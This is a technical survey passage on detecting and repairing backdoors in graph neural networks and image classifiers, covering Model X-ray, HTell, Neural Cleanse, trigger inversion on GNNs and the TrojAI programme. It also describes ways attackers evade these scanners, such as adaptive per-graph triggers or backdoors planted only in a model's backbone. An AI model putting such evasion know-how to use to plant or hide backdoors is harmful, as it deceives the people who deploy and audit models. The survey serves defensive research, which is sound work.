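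The gap in homophily between poisoned and clean nodes is sometimes tiny. UGBA's trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv averaged 0.80, compared with 0.83 for clean nodes. On Flickr, SPEAR's poisoned nodes averaged 0.31 and clean nodes 0.32. The accompanying theorem shows only that poisoned nodes have lower homophily on average, so it doesn't guarantee that a threshold can separate them from clean ones.

CoGBD therefore trains an autoencoder to rebuild both a node's features and those of its neighbourhood, and adds a penalty when the two don't match. It marks the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious, cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains a new classifier to be less confident about the labels of suspected target nodes. On OGB-arxiv, 3% is about 4,100 nodes, but the subgraph attacks planted or altered only about 2,260. At least 45% of the marked nodes must therefore be clean,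 which is why CoGBD weights each node by how suspicious it looks. (The printed formula gives nodes with larger errors a lower suspicion score, the reverse of its description, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.)

With CoGBD, the ASR was below 3% in 15 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset. The exception was SPEAR on the citation network PubMed, at 7.3%. With RIGBD, which drops edges at random, SPEAR's ASR was between 62% and almost 100%. Clean accuracy with CoGBD stayed close to that of the undefended model.

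As published, CoGBD needs the training graph and produces a new model. But the homophily measure needs only features and edges, so a defender could compute it for each submitted node and flag low values. Clean nodes can also have low values, such as a paper in a citation network that applies methods from one field to another and has little in common with most of the papers it cites. On Cora, clean nodes average only 0.18 and UGBA's poisoned nodes average 0.13, so a filter based on this measure alone would probably flag many clean nodes or miss most of the poisoned ones.

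## Can the shape of the decision boundary show that a model is backdoored?

A defender can scan the model once before using it, instead of checking every input as it arrives. One kind of scanner maps which class the model assigns to different parts of the input space, because a backdoor may give the target class far more of that space than it would have otherwise. This works fairly well on image models. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no test of it on backdoored GNNs. The method also doesn't transfer directly to graphs, because there is no obvious point halfway between two graphs.

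### How Model X-ray maps a model

*Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scanner built for image classifiers and tested only on images. The defender needs hard labels from the model and a small set of clean images that covers every class.

To a model, an image is a list of numbers, so three clean images $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are three points, and one flat plane runs through them. Model X-ray sets up two perpendicular directions on that plane:

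$$e_1 = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\|x_2 - x_1\|}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{v - \langle v, e_1\rangle e_1}{\|v - \langle v, e_1\rangle e_1\|}, \qquad v = x_3 - x_1$$

Every point on the plane has the form $x_1 + a e_1 + b e_2$, which is a list of pixel values, so the model can classify it. Model X-ray lays a grid of 100 by 100 points over part of the plane, gets the model's label for each point, and colours the point by class. The result is a map of the model's decision regions on that slice of the input space.

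Su and colleagues extend the map beyond the three images by a factor of five in every direction. If that factor multiplies the triangle's width and height, which seems to be the meaning, only about 40 of the 10,000 points lie inside the triangle, and the rest are extrapolations. A pixel that is 0.2 in one image and 0.8 in another can reach 3.2, although real pixels run from 0 to 1. A rented service that accepts only ordinary image files couldn't receive such inputs, so the method needs slightly more black-box access than hard labels alone.

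Model X-ray repeats this for 20 sets of three images and averages the results, which takes 60 clean images and 200,000 queries. GraphProt, which uses five queries per graph, one for each vote, could shield 40,000 graphs with that many queries, but Model X-ray only needs to scan a model once. Su and colleagues found that using fewer maps or coarser grids made detection only slightly worse on CIFAR-10, so a defender who pays per query could save money by doing so.

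### Two scores for a map

Let $p_m$ be the share of the map that the model assigns to class $m$. The first score is the share held by the classes of the three clean images, which Su and colleagues call ATS (areas dominated by triple samples). The second is the Rényi entropy of all the shares, which measures how evenly the classes divide the map:

$$\text{ATS} = \sum_{m \in \{\text{classes of } x_1, x_2, x_3\}} p_m, \qquad \text{RE} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_m p_m^{\alpha}$$

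With ten classes and natural logarithms, RE is 2.30 if every class has an equal share and 0 if one class has everything. Su and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10.

Here are two invented maps for clean images of a cat, a horse and a truck. The attacker's target class is "bird":

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 30% | 5% |
| Horse | 25% | 4% |
| Truck | 20% | 4% |
| Ship | 15% | 2% |
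| Bird | 10% | 85% |
| **ATS** | **0.75** | **0.13** |
| **RE** | **1.32** | **0.18** |

For the backdoored map, $0.85^{10}$ is about 0.197 and the other terms are negligible. The logarithm of 0.197 is −1.63, and dividing it by $1 - 10 = -9$ gives an RE of 0.18. At $\alpha = 10$, the largest share determines almost all of the score, so RE is close to a test of whether any single class covers most of the map. The class with the largest share is the defender's best guess at the target class. In some of Su and colleagues' backdoored models, the target class covered 80% to 90% of the map.

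They suggest that training on a trigger creates a shortcut to the target class, so even a modest change to a clean image can move it into that class. They also cite Rajabi and colleagues' finding that triggered inputs lie far from the boundary, which would fit a large target region. Both ideas are plausible, but neither directly explains why a plane through three clean images should show the effect so clearly when the plane needn't contain the trigger.

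### Detection results on images

Su and colleagues used four image datasets, with one type of network for each. For every dataset, they trained 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Average AUROC over seven attacks | ATS | RE | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | MNTD |
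|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.863 | 0.603 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.890 | 0.743 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.911 | 0.874 | 0.703 | 0.582 |
| ImageNet-10 | 0.944 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.207 | 0.527 |

Neural Cleanse relies on trigger inversion, which the next section covers. MM-BD measures how far each class's score can be pushed above the others, and MNTD trains a second model to recognise backdoored models from their outputs. All three need more access to the model than Model X-ray does. MM-BD's 0.207 on ImageNet-10 is far worse than guessing, which means it usually ranked clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones on that dataset.

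ATS and RE are noticeably weaker against some attacks than on average. On CIFAR-10, ATS has an AUROC of only 0.747 against BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. RE has an AUROC of only 0.740 against TrojanNN, which tunes the trigger to activate particular neurons.

One of the seven attacks, LIRA, shouldn't count for much. The LIRA models were right on only 13% of clean traffic signs and 16% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 90% and 71% for clean models, so a buyer would reject them after a basic accuracy test. Leaving LIRA out lowers the averages on those datasets by less than 0.02, which doesn't change the overall result.

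Several kinds of backdoor weaken or defeat the method:

- Blended, which mixes a faint trigger image into the whole picture, gets past RE.
- WaNet, which warps the image slightly, makes the clean classes' share larger than in a clean model. The map still looks unusual, but a rule that flags low values of ATS would pass the model.
- If each of the ten classes has its own target, no single class takes over. In a CIFAR-10 test with a simple patch trigger, AUROC fell from 1.000 for a single target to 0.746 for ATS and 0.423 for RE.
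- When the attacker poisons only 1% of the training images, the maps change less, although some of the attacks also work less well at that rate.

### The threshold needs other models

AUROC measures how well the scores rank many models, but a company with one model needs a threshold for rejecting it. Su and colleagues choose the threshold that best separates clean from backdoored models in a small set whose status they know. They flag any model that scores at or below the threshold, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.184 for ATS and 0.873 for RE. An RE of 0.873 corresponds to one class covering about 46% of the map, if no other class comes close.

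The thresholds vary a lot between datasets. The ATS threshold is 0.134 on GTSRB but only 0.040 on CIFAR-100, where three classes out of 100 would hold 3% of an evenly divided map. A defender with a new kind of data therefore can't reuse a threshold from another dataset. Setting a new one requires training clean and backdoored models, which takes more than the sixty clean images that are enough to scan a model.

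Su and colleagues tested the thresholds on models from a public collection. The accuracy was 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100. These figures are consistent with 14, 15 and 16 correct verdicts out of 16, which would be the total for each dataset if both scores were used to judge one clean and seven backdoored models. If so, the test included only one clean model per dataset, too few to show how often the method would flag a clean model as backdoored.

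### Does a backdoor bend the boundary?

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues studied the same question with a much larger collection of image models. They trained 3,460 models, about half of them clean, on three datasets and added public models from a competition run by the US standards agency NIST.

They first measured the margin, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest decision boundary. When every triggered image went to a single target class, the margin was always smaller than in clean models, by 40% on the NIST models, 20% on MNIST and less than 3% on CIFAR-10. When different classes had different targets, the margin on CIFAR-10 and on the clothing images of FashionMNIST was slightly larger than in clean models. So a small margin is at best a sign of a backdoor with a single target class, which is one common kind.

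The directions in which clean images reach the decision boundary tend to line up more in a backdoored model than in a clean one, so one change to the pixels can push many images across. A detector based on this difference computes such a change from 40 images per class, applies it to other clean images and flags the model if it misclassifies at least half of them. Computing the change requires gradients, so the defender must have the model's weights.

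The detector correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models, 86.4% of the MNIST models and between 73% and 85% of the models in three rounds of the NIST competition. Accuracy was 61.1% in a fourth round, for which NIST had trained the models to resist small adversarial changes. Edraki and colleagues think this training reshapes the boundary as well, though they also had only five images per class.

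The detector seems sensitive to its settings, although the paper describes it as not very sensitive. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 98.7% when the size of the pixel change is 10, but falls to 76.1% at 7.5 and 69.4% at 12.5. A defender who doesn't already have many labelled models would have trouble finding the right value.

Together, the image results are fairly convincing evidence that backdoors often change the decision boundary. A universal rule for detecting backdoors from its shape seems less likely, because ordinary differences in training change the boundary too.

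### Probing only the last layers

A faster method doesn't use images. Most classifiers have a backbone, which turns the input into a vector of features, and a head, the last layer or few layers, which turns that vector into class scores. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed random vectors into the head. If a backdoor has enlarged the target class's region, unusually many of these vectors should fall into it.

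Their method, HTell, averages the head's probabilities for each class $i$ over $N$ random vectors:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{n,i}$$

If the largest $r_i$ exceeds a threshold, it flags the model and names the corresponding class as the target. For one type of network, it uses a closely related score. The defender needs no data or gradients, but must be able to query the head separately, which a rented service wouldn't normally allow.

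On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. In a smaller comparison, MM-BD detected 35% of the backdoored models and flagged 19% of the clean ones, while BARBIE, another recent detector, detected 88% but flagged 59%. Model X-ray wasn't included, so the two boundary methods weren't compared directly.

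MM-BD's poor result is a reason to be cautious about all of these tables. It ranked CIFAR-10 models quite well in Su and colleagues' tests, but caught only 32% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models here. Part of the gap comes from the stricter test, which also required it to identify the right target. But the choice of networks and attacks evidently matters a great deal, and in both cases the researchers who made that choice were promoting their own method.

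HTell also needs calibration. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the threshold and the kind of random vector for each type of network. The wrong kind of vector can make HTell miss many more backdoored models. For EfficientNet, HTell caught 96.8% of them with vectors drawn from a bell curve, but 62.5% with vectors whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker can also evade HTell by training a clean model, freezing its head and planting the backdoor only in the backbone, which lowers the detection rate to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on GTSRB.

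### Three graphs don't span a plane

Model X-ray can interpolate between two images because they have the same number of pixels and each pixel in one corresponds to the pixel at the same position in the other. Graphs have neither property. For example, a molecule with 16 atoms and one with 20 have feature tables of different sizes, and nothing determines which atom in the first corresponds to which atom in the second.

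Averaging two copies of the same graph can produce a different graph if their nodes are numbered differently. Suppose two files describe the same chain of three atoms. In one file the middle atom is number 2, so the bonds are 1–2 and 2–3. In the other it is number 3, so the bonds are 1–3 and 2–3. Averaging the two tables of bonds gives a full bond between 2 and 3 and half a bond on each of the other two pairs, so the point halfway between the molecule and itself is a triangle. Renumbering the second file to match the first would give back the original chain, but a 16-atom molecule has about 21 trillion possible numberings.

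A service that accepts molecules will reject one with half a bond, and rounding the bond to 0 or 1 makes the map jump from one graph to another. Extrapolation is worse because it can make edge weights negative. At five times the distance from one graph to another, an edge that exists only in the second has weight 5, and one that exists only in the first has weight −4. A GCN divides by the square root of each node's total edge weight, which is not a real number when the total is negative.

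Node classifiers avoid some of this because all nodes in a network have equally long feature lists, so three of them do span a plane. But the model's answer also depends on a node's neighbours, and an invented point on the plane has none. *GrOVe* (2023), a method for recognising stolen GNNs, runs into the same problem with a technique from image models that measures distance to the boundary by adding noise, since it isn't clear how to do that when the data points are connected.

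A defender could also keep one graph's edges fixed and vary only its features, as MDTD does when it measures distances. Three feature tables for the same graph are enough to define a plane, and a map of the decision boundary on that plane might reveal a GTA backdoor, which responds to features. It would probably show little of an SBA backdoor, whose shortcut to the target class depends on edges.

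### Substitutes for the plane

A defender with access to the model's internals can map the decision boundary using the vectors that the readout step produces. These vectors all have the same number of dimensions, whatever the size of the graph, so the vectors from three graphs can define a plane for the map.

In *GNNBoundary*, Wang and Shen (2024) study the decision boundaries of ordinary GNNs. They take one graph from each of two classes, follow a straight line between their vectors in the last hidden layer, and check whether the line crosses a third class. They repeat this for 10,000 pairs of graphs to find which classes are neighbours. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, six of the 15 possible pairs of classes met their test for being neighbours.

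The last hidden layer is convenient because its decision boundaries are straight, but a map drawn there can't reproduce the most striking pattern in Model X-ray, where the target class of a backdoored image model surrounds the three clean images on all sides. The straight boundaries make each class's region convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, so a region that surrounded the three graphs would also have to contain them. A defender could still measure whether one class's region is too large, or draw the map at an earlier layer, where boundaries can curve. In either case, many points on the map won't correspond to any real graph.

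HTell seems easier to adapt, because it needs no points between graphs. The defender would only have to feed random vectors into the classifier that follows the readout. GTA is a promising case, because the user puts a new classifier on top of the backdoored GNN. Yu, Yin and colleagues tested this situation on images, training a new head on a backdoored backbone, and detected 119 of 120 models. But the defender would have to find a new range for the random vectors, since a readout that sums node values gives larger numbers for larger graphs.

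The second substitute is to let edges take any strength between 0 and 1. Wang and Shen do this to generate boundary graphs, which are artificial graphs that the model can't decide about. They give each possible edge an adjustable number $\omega_{ij}$ and compute its strength as

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij} + \log\epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau = 0.15$. The small $\tau$ pushes most strengths close to 0 or 1. With $\omega_{ij} = 0$ and $\epsilon = 0.6$, for instance, the strength is already 0.94. Because the strength changes smoothly with $\omega_{ij}$, the defender can use gradients to adjust all the edges until the model gives each of two chosen classes a probability between 0.45 and 0.55.

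This search succeeded in 57% to 100% of runs, depending on the pair of classes. Joining a graph from each class with a random edge worked badly. On one pair of artificial classes, the joined graphs had average class probabilities of 4% and 95%, which is far from the boundary.

Boundary graphs let the defender estimate the margin between two classes as the smallest distance between their vectors:

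$$\Phi(c_1, c_2) = \min \big\| \phi(G_{c_1}) - \phi(G_{c_1 \| c_2}) \big\|$$

Here $\phi$ gives a graph's vector after the readout, $G_{c_1}$ is a graph of class $c_1$, and $G_{c_1 \| c_2}$ is a boundary graph between $c_1$ and $c_2$. If Odyssey's finding about single-target backdoors holds for graphs, every other class should have an unusually small margin to the target class. This is a guess, because Wang and Shen tested no backdoored models. They did find that models tend to confuse classes with small margins between them, even without a backdoor. On COLLAB, researchers in high-energy physics lie closer to the boundary with astrophysics than to the one with condensed matter, and the model confuses them with astrophysicists more often. A scanner would have to distinguish these ordinary small margins from those caused by a backdoor.

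### What black-box queries reveal about a GNN's boundary

All of these substitutes require access to the model's internals. For a rented model, the closest evidence comes from work on model theft, where an owner wants to show that someone else's GNN is a copy of their own.

*Black-Box Verification for GNN Ownership Via Decision Boundary Fingerprints* (2026) presents Canary, which uses only the suspect model's scores. The verifier trains two stand-in models, one that imitates a stolen copy and one that is independent, then generates subgraphs on which the two disagree as much as possible and sends them to the suspect model. *A Robust Watermark-based Fingerprint Framework for GNNs Ownership Verification* (2026) describes Canary as adjusting node features to find samples near the decision boundary. In tests on six datasets, Canary detected copies made by ten kinds of theft. *CITED* (2026) also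 places its test inputs near the boundary, and one version compares only predicted labels.

A few well-chosen graphs can therefore reveal details of a GNN's decision boundary without access to the model's internals or a map of the boundary. But an owner can compare against the original model, while someone scanning for a backdoor has no clean version of the same model. The scanner would have to train many clean and backdoored GNNs, look for graphs on which the two groups differ, and hope that the unknown backdoor resembles the ones in training. MNTD works similarly on images, but it did little better than guessing in Su and colleagues' tests, where it learned from 1,024 clean and 1,024 backdoored models.

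### The missing test on graphs

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues listed detecting backdoored GNNs as future work. In 2024, Yang and colleagues wrote that existing detectors for graphs needed the training graphs and the model's parameters, and that black-box detection had yet to be developed.

Most of the usual datasets would also make a poor first test of boundary maps. AIDS, NCI1, PROTEINS and DHFR have two classes each. If the three clean graphs include both classes, ATS is 100% for every model, backdoored or not. COLLAB has three classes, so one graph from each gives the same result. RE can't exceed 0.69 with two classes, so the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.873 would flag every two-class model as backdoored. The defender could choose all three graphs from one class, but a clean model may well assign most of the map to the other class because that class is more common. HTell would have the same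 problem, since a clean model can also assign most random vectors to one of two classes.

The remaining dataset of the six used to test GraphProt is ENZYMES. The GNN that Wang and Shen trained on it classified only 52% of test graphs correctly, so even a clean model's decision-boundary map would probably be messy.

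## Can a scanner find a backdoor by searching for its trigger?

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to look for a small change that makes a model assign many inputs to the same class. It has caught many backdoored image models, mostly ones whose triggered inputs all share one small pattern. A search of preprints in October 2026 found only one test of it on backdoored GNNs, by Xi and colleagues. Their scanner could tell a clean GNN from GNNs with a fixed trigger, but not from one with GTA's triggers, which vary from graph to graph.

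### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) scans an image classifier by treating each class in turn as a possible target. The defender needs some correctly labelled clean images, and needs the model's weights because the search uses gradients.

A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern of colours $\Delta$, and a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The search applies the same pattern and mask to every clean image $x$:

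$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For a possible target class $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t,\ f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ assigns the altered image to $y_t$. The mask's size, $|m|$, is the sum of its values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the search toward smaller masks. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the model still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to $y_t$.

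This gives one mask size $s_i$ for each class $i$, and a backdoor's target class should have an unusually small one. To decide what counts as unusual, they compute

$$\text{anomaly index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances $|s_i - \text{median}(s)|$. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The scanner flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

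Suppose a model has four classes, and the search finds these mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from the median (42) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 0.27 |
| B | 44 | 2 | 0.27 |
| C | 50 | 8 | 1.08 |
| D | 9 | 33 | 4.45 |

The median distance is 5, so the denominator is 7.41, and the defender flags class D. But four classes are hardly enough for this test. If a clean model had mask sizes of 30, 40, 44 and 46, the first class would have an index of 2.70, and the defender would flag it too.

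### What the search measures about the decision boundary

The mask size measures how far the other classes' inputs must move to reach one class's region when the same change is applied to all of them. An ordinary distance to the boundary is instead measured separately for each input, along its shortest route. The shared change must be at least as large as the change that the farthest of those inputs needs on its own.

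In a clean model, the smallest change that moves two inputs across the decision boundary is usually larger than the change either input needs alone, because different inputs need different changes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) tested this in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* on 50 pairs of images from each of six clean models, and it held for most pairs.

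A backdoor gives all inputs a short route in the same direction. Wang and colleagues express this as

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_{\forall \to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall \to i}$ is the smallest change that moves every input into class $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger. The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every input, because the trigger is itself such a change. The second is an assumption that the attacker kept the trigger small to hide it.

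This is compatible with Rajabi and colleagues' finding that triggered inputs lie far from the boundary. A clean input can be close to the target region in the direction of the trigger, and adding the full trigger can move it well past the boundary.

### Results on images

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored image models. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean versions all stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the scanner also flagged classes that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face-recognition model.

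The recovered trigger doesn't always look like the attacker's. On handwritten digits, the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the same corner as the real 16-pixel square. Another model had a trigger that the attacker had tuned to activate particular neurons. The real trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found a mask of size 311 elsewhere in the image. This mask activated many of the same neurons as the real trigger, so it was still good evidence of a backdoor.

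The method becomes less reliable when the attacker departs from a single small trigger:

- On traffic signs, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. On the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it still worked with a trigger covering 39%.
- Separate triggers for many target classes make small masks common, so none stands out. This happened on traffic signs with more than eight of the 43 classes, and on handwritten digits with more than three of the ten.
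- A trigger that works only on inputs from one class requires a separate search for every ordered pair of classes. A model with six classes would need 30 searches instead of six.

The size limit could matter for molecules, where a five-atom trigger is about a third of an average graph in the AIDS dataset, though shares of atoms and pixels aren't directly comparable. When Su and colleagues later tested Neural Cleanse on images, it separated backdoored models from clean ones less well than in the original paper.

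### The test on backdoored graph models

Xi and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to graphs by replacing the mask size with the cost of swapping part of a graph for a trigger. If the trigger $g_t$ replaces a subgraph $g$ of the same number of nodes, the cost is the sum of the absolute differences between their nodes' features, which here include information about the edges. For each class $y$, the search solves

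$$\min_{g_t} \sum_{G} \min_{g \subset G} \text{cost}(g_t, g) \quad \text{such that the model assigns every altered } G \text{ to } y$$

where $G$ runs over the clean graphs from the other classes. They call the result the minimum perturbation cost.

The inner minimum is needed because a trigger has no fixed place in a graph. An image trigger can occupy the same pixels in every picture, but a four-node trigger can replace any four atoms of a 16-atom molecule. There are 1,820 ways to choose the atoms and 24 ways to match them to the trigger's nodes, which gives 43,680 possible placements per molecule.

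Xi and colleagues took a GNN that someone else had pre-trained on 456,000 molecules and used it to predict toxicity. They scanned a clean version and three backdoored ones for comparison. One backdoor came from GTA and the others from two simpler attacks, BL-I and BL-II, which use the same trigger for every graph. All three attacks targeted class 1, and the scan used 100 molecules from each of the two classes.

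They ran three searches. The first looked for a single trigger with fixed edges and features, the second fixed the edges but let the features vary with the graph, and the third let both vary.

They then used a one-tailed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the costs for the two classes. This test plots, for each class, the share of costs that fall below every possible value, and measures the largest gap between the two curves in one direction. Their null hypothesis was that the target class has the lower costs, as a backdoor would produce. A small p-value is therefore evidence against a backdoor, and a large one is the suspicious result:

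| What the search could adapt to each graph | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.0 | 0.18 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Features | $5.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.0 | 0.26 | $1.3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Edges and features | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.17 | 0.084 | $9.3 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The two fixed-trigger models have large p-values in every search, although 0.084 is a weak signal. GTA's values are all below 0.001, like the clean model's, so the test gives no reason to suspect it. In this setting, with 1% of the user's data, GTA also had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 96.4%, compared with 83.5% for BL-I and 86.0% for BL-II.

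A large p-value means only that the costs don't contradict the hypothesis, so it doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The table also has just one clean model, so it can't show how often clean GNNs would look suspicious.

A more basic problem is that Xi and colleagues knew class 1 was the target and tested only that class, while a defender would have to test both. The clean model's tiny p-values mean that reaching class 1 tends to take larger changes than reaching class 0. Xi and colleagues attribute such differences to the data, since the changes needed vary between classes even without a backdoor. If the defender tested class 0 as the suspected target, the clean model would probably have a large p-value, just like a backdoored one. The defender would need several clean models for the same task to know what difference between the classes is normal.

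### Why adaptive triggers hide from the search

Suppose moving ten clean molecules into an untargeted class requires a shared change of size 20. If an attacker plants a fixed trigger of size 4, moving them into the target class requires a shared change of only 4, so that class stands out.

Suppose instead that the attacker gives each molecule its own trigger of size 2, which works on no other molecule. A single pattern that moves all ten molecules might have to combine all ten triggers, for a total size of 20. The class would then look clean to the scanner, even though every molecule is closer to the target class than it was under the fixed trigger.

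This example is extreme, because GTA's triggers may have something in common, as a single small network generates them all. But Xi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that Neural Cleanse assumes one shortcut for all inputs, while GTA may give each graph its own.

The broadest search could adapt to each graph, but it still missed GTA. Costs fell on every model, including the clean one, as the search gained freedom. A search that can treat each graph separately will also find ordinary adversarial changes, which exist even in clean models. The extra freedom also weakened the evidence against the fixed triggers, with BL-I's p-value falling from 1.0 to 0.17.

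### Two classes leave nothing to compare

Neural Cleanse's outlier test can't work on two-class datasets such as AIDS. The median of two mask sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation (MAD). Both classes therefore always have an index of $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, whether the sizes are 40 and 44 or 1 and 1,000.

With three classes, as in COLLAB, the result depends on how close in size the two larger masks are. Sizes of 9, 40 and 50 give the smallest mask an index of 2.09, so the defender flags it. If the largest size is 51 instead, the index drops to 1.90 and the model passes.

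Xiang and colleagues look for a backdoor without comparing classes. They find the smallest change that moves one clean image into the other class, apply it to the other clean images from the same original class, and record the share that also change class. They repeat the search from several random starting points because different small changes may work on different images. The share, averaged over every image used for the search, is the expected transferability (ET). If ET is above one half, they flag the class that the images moved into.

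The threshold comes from considering two random images from the same class. Let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the chance that each image's change also works on the other, $P_{\text{one}}$ the chance that this holds in only one direction, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the chance that it holds in neither. Then

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{one}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

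ET is therefore above one half exactly when changes transfer in both directions more often than in neither. For instance, if $P_{\text{both}}$ is 0.1 and $P_{\text{neither}}$ is 0.7, ET is 0.2. If a backdoor raises $P_{\text{both}}$ to 0.8 and lowers $P_{\text{neither}}$ to 0.05, ET is about 0.88.

They tested the method on two-class image models, with 20 clean images per class. It identified the attack and all its target classes in 136 of 145 models whose triggers were patterns added to the image's pixel values, and in 103 of 105 models whose triggers were patches that replaced part of the image. The version for added patterns raised no false alarms on 145 clean models, and the version for patches raised 14. A defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger would have to run both versions and would wrongly reject about 10% of clean models.

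The method would be worth trying on graphs, but the threshold of one half may be too low. It relies on changes rarely transferring from one graph to another in a clean model. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a random trigger into COLLAB graphs, the share that a clean model assigned to the target class rose from 25% to 52%. At least 36% of the graphs it had assigned to other classes must have moved to the target class, even though nobody had optimised the trigger. A change chosen to cross the boundary might move more than half of the graphs even without a backdoor. The method could also miss GTA, because a trigger made for one graph may not work on another.

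### Evidence from other kinds of model

Inversion has a much longer record outside graphs. In 2020, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a programme called TrojAI to develop scanners for finished models. The NIST models in Edraki and colleagues' study came from this programme. The results below are for image models, text models and models that combine the two, not GNNs.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes inversion as "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model, is faster and works best on small models when the defender has other models for reference. Many GNNs have only a few layers and take little compute to train, so weight analysis might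 rank higher for them than it did overall.

Some of the inversion scanners also depended heavily on example models. TopoTrigger searches for several different candidate triggers and favours ones whose pixels are connected. A second network, trained on known clean and backdoored models, then uses the candidates to predict whether the scanned model has a backdoor. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models. A defender could train many small GNNs as examples, but would have to guess which attacks to include.

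Clean models can also have natural triggers, which are ordinary features strong enough to change the predicted class. They caused many false alarms in TrojAI. On graphs, a toxic group of atoms could do the same. If a clean model correctly predicts "toxic" whenever this group is added to a harmless molecule, an inversion search will find a small change that works on every input.

Ex-Ray is a method for dismissing such alarms. It finds the internal neurons that distinguish two classes on clean inputs, then checks whether the candidate trigger works through the same neurons. If the overlap is large, it treats the trigger as natural. Reese and colleagues report that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%.

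Work on text suggests that discrete inputs needn't prevent a search. A sentence can't contain half a word, just as a molecule can't contain half a bond, so PICCOLO replaces a word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust smoothly. It then picks out likely trigger words and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. A GNN scanner could similarly search over the adjustable edge strengths that Wang and Shen used to generate boundary graphs.

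UNICORN, another image scanner, may offer a way to handle adaptive triggers. It searches for a transformation of the input together with the mask and pattern, so it can recover triggers that aren't a fixed patch of pixels. The triggers it recovered had an average ASR of 95.6% across eight attacks. A defender against GTA could similarly search for the network that generates the triggers, but would have to restrict that network carefully, since a flexible one could probably fool a clean GNN too.

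Reese and colleagues also stress that inversion takes a lot of computing power and that adapting a scanner to a different kind of model took the teams significant work. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* points out that even a good search can fail against an attacker who prepares for it. A later section covers such attacks.

### Recent work on GNNs

The search of preprints found no inversion scanner from 2025 or 2026 tested on GNNs. Recent defences mostly look for trigger nodes in a graph that contains them, as Yang and colleagues do with PRAETORIAN. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) identifies suspicious nodes in the training graph by their unusual similarity to one another, then uses them to train a detector for new graphs. Neither can scan a finished model without triggered data.

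The most similar method is GCleaner, from *No Matter What You Do* (2024), which recovers a trigger from a GNN so that the defender can train the model to ignore it. Inversion is easier for repair than for detection in one respect, because a defender who already suspects a backdoor needs a pattern that activates it but doesn't need a threshold that separates backdoored models from clean ones.

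## Can a backdoored graph model be repaired?

A company that has downloaded a model file can try to remove a backdoor by changing the model's weights. Two recent methods for graph classifiers need only a few dozen to 150 clean graphs. In tests, they lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from an average of 88% to below 7%, and clean accuracy usually fell by less than three points. However, largely the same group developed and tested both methods, and a low ASR doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

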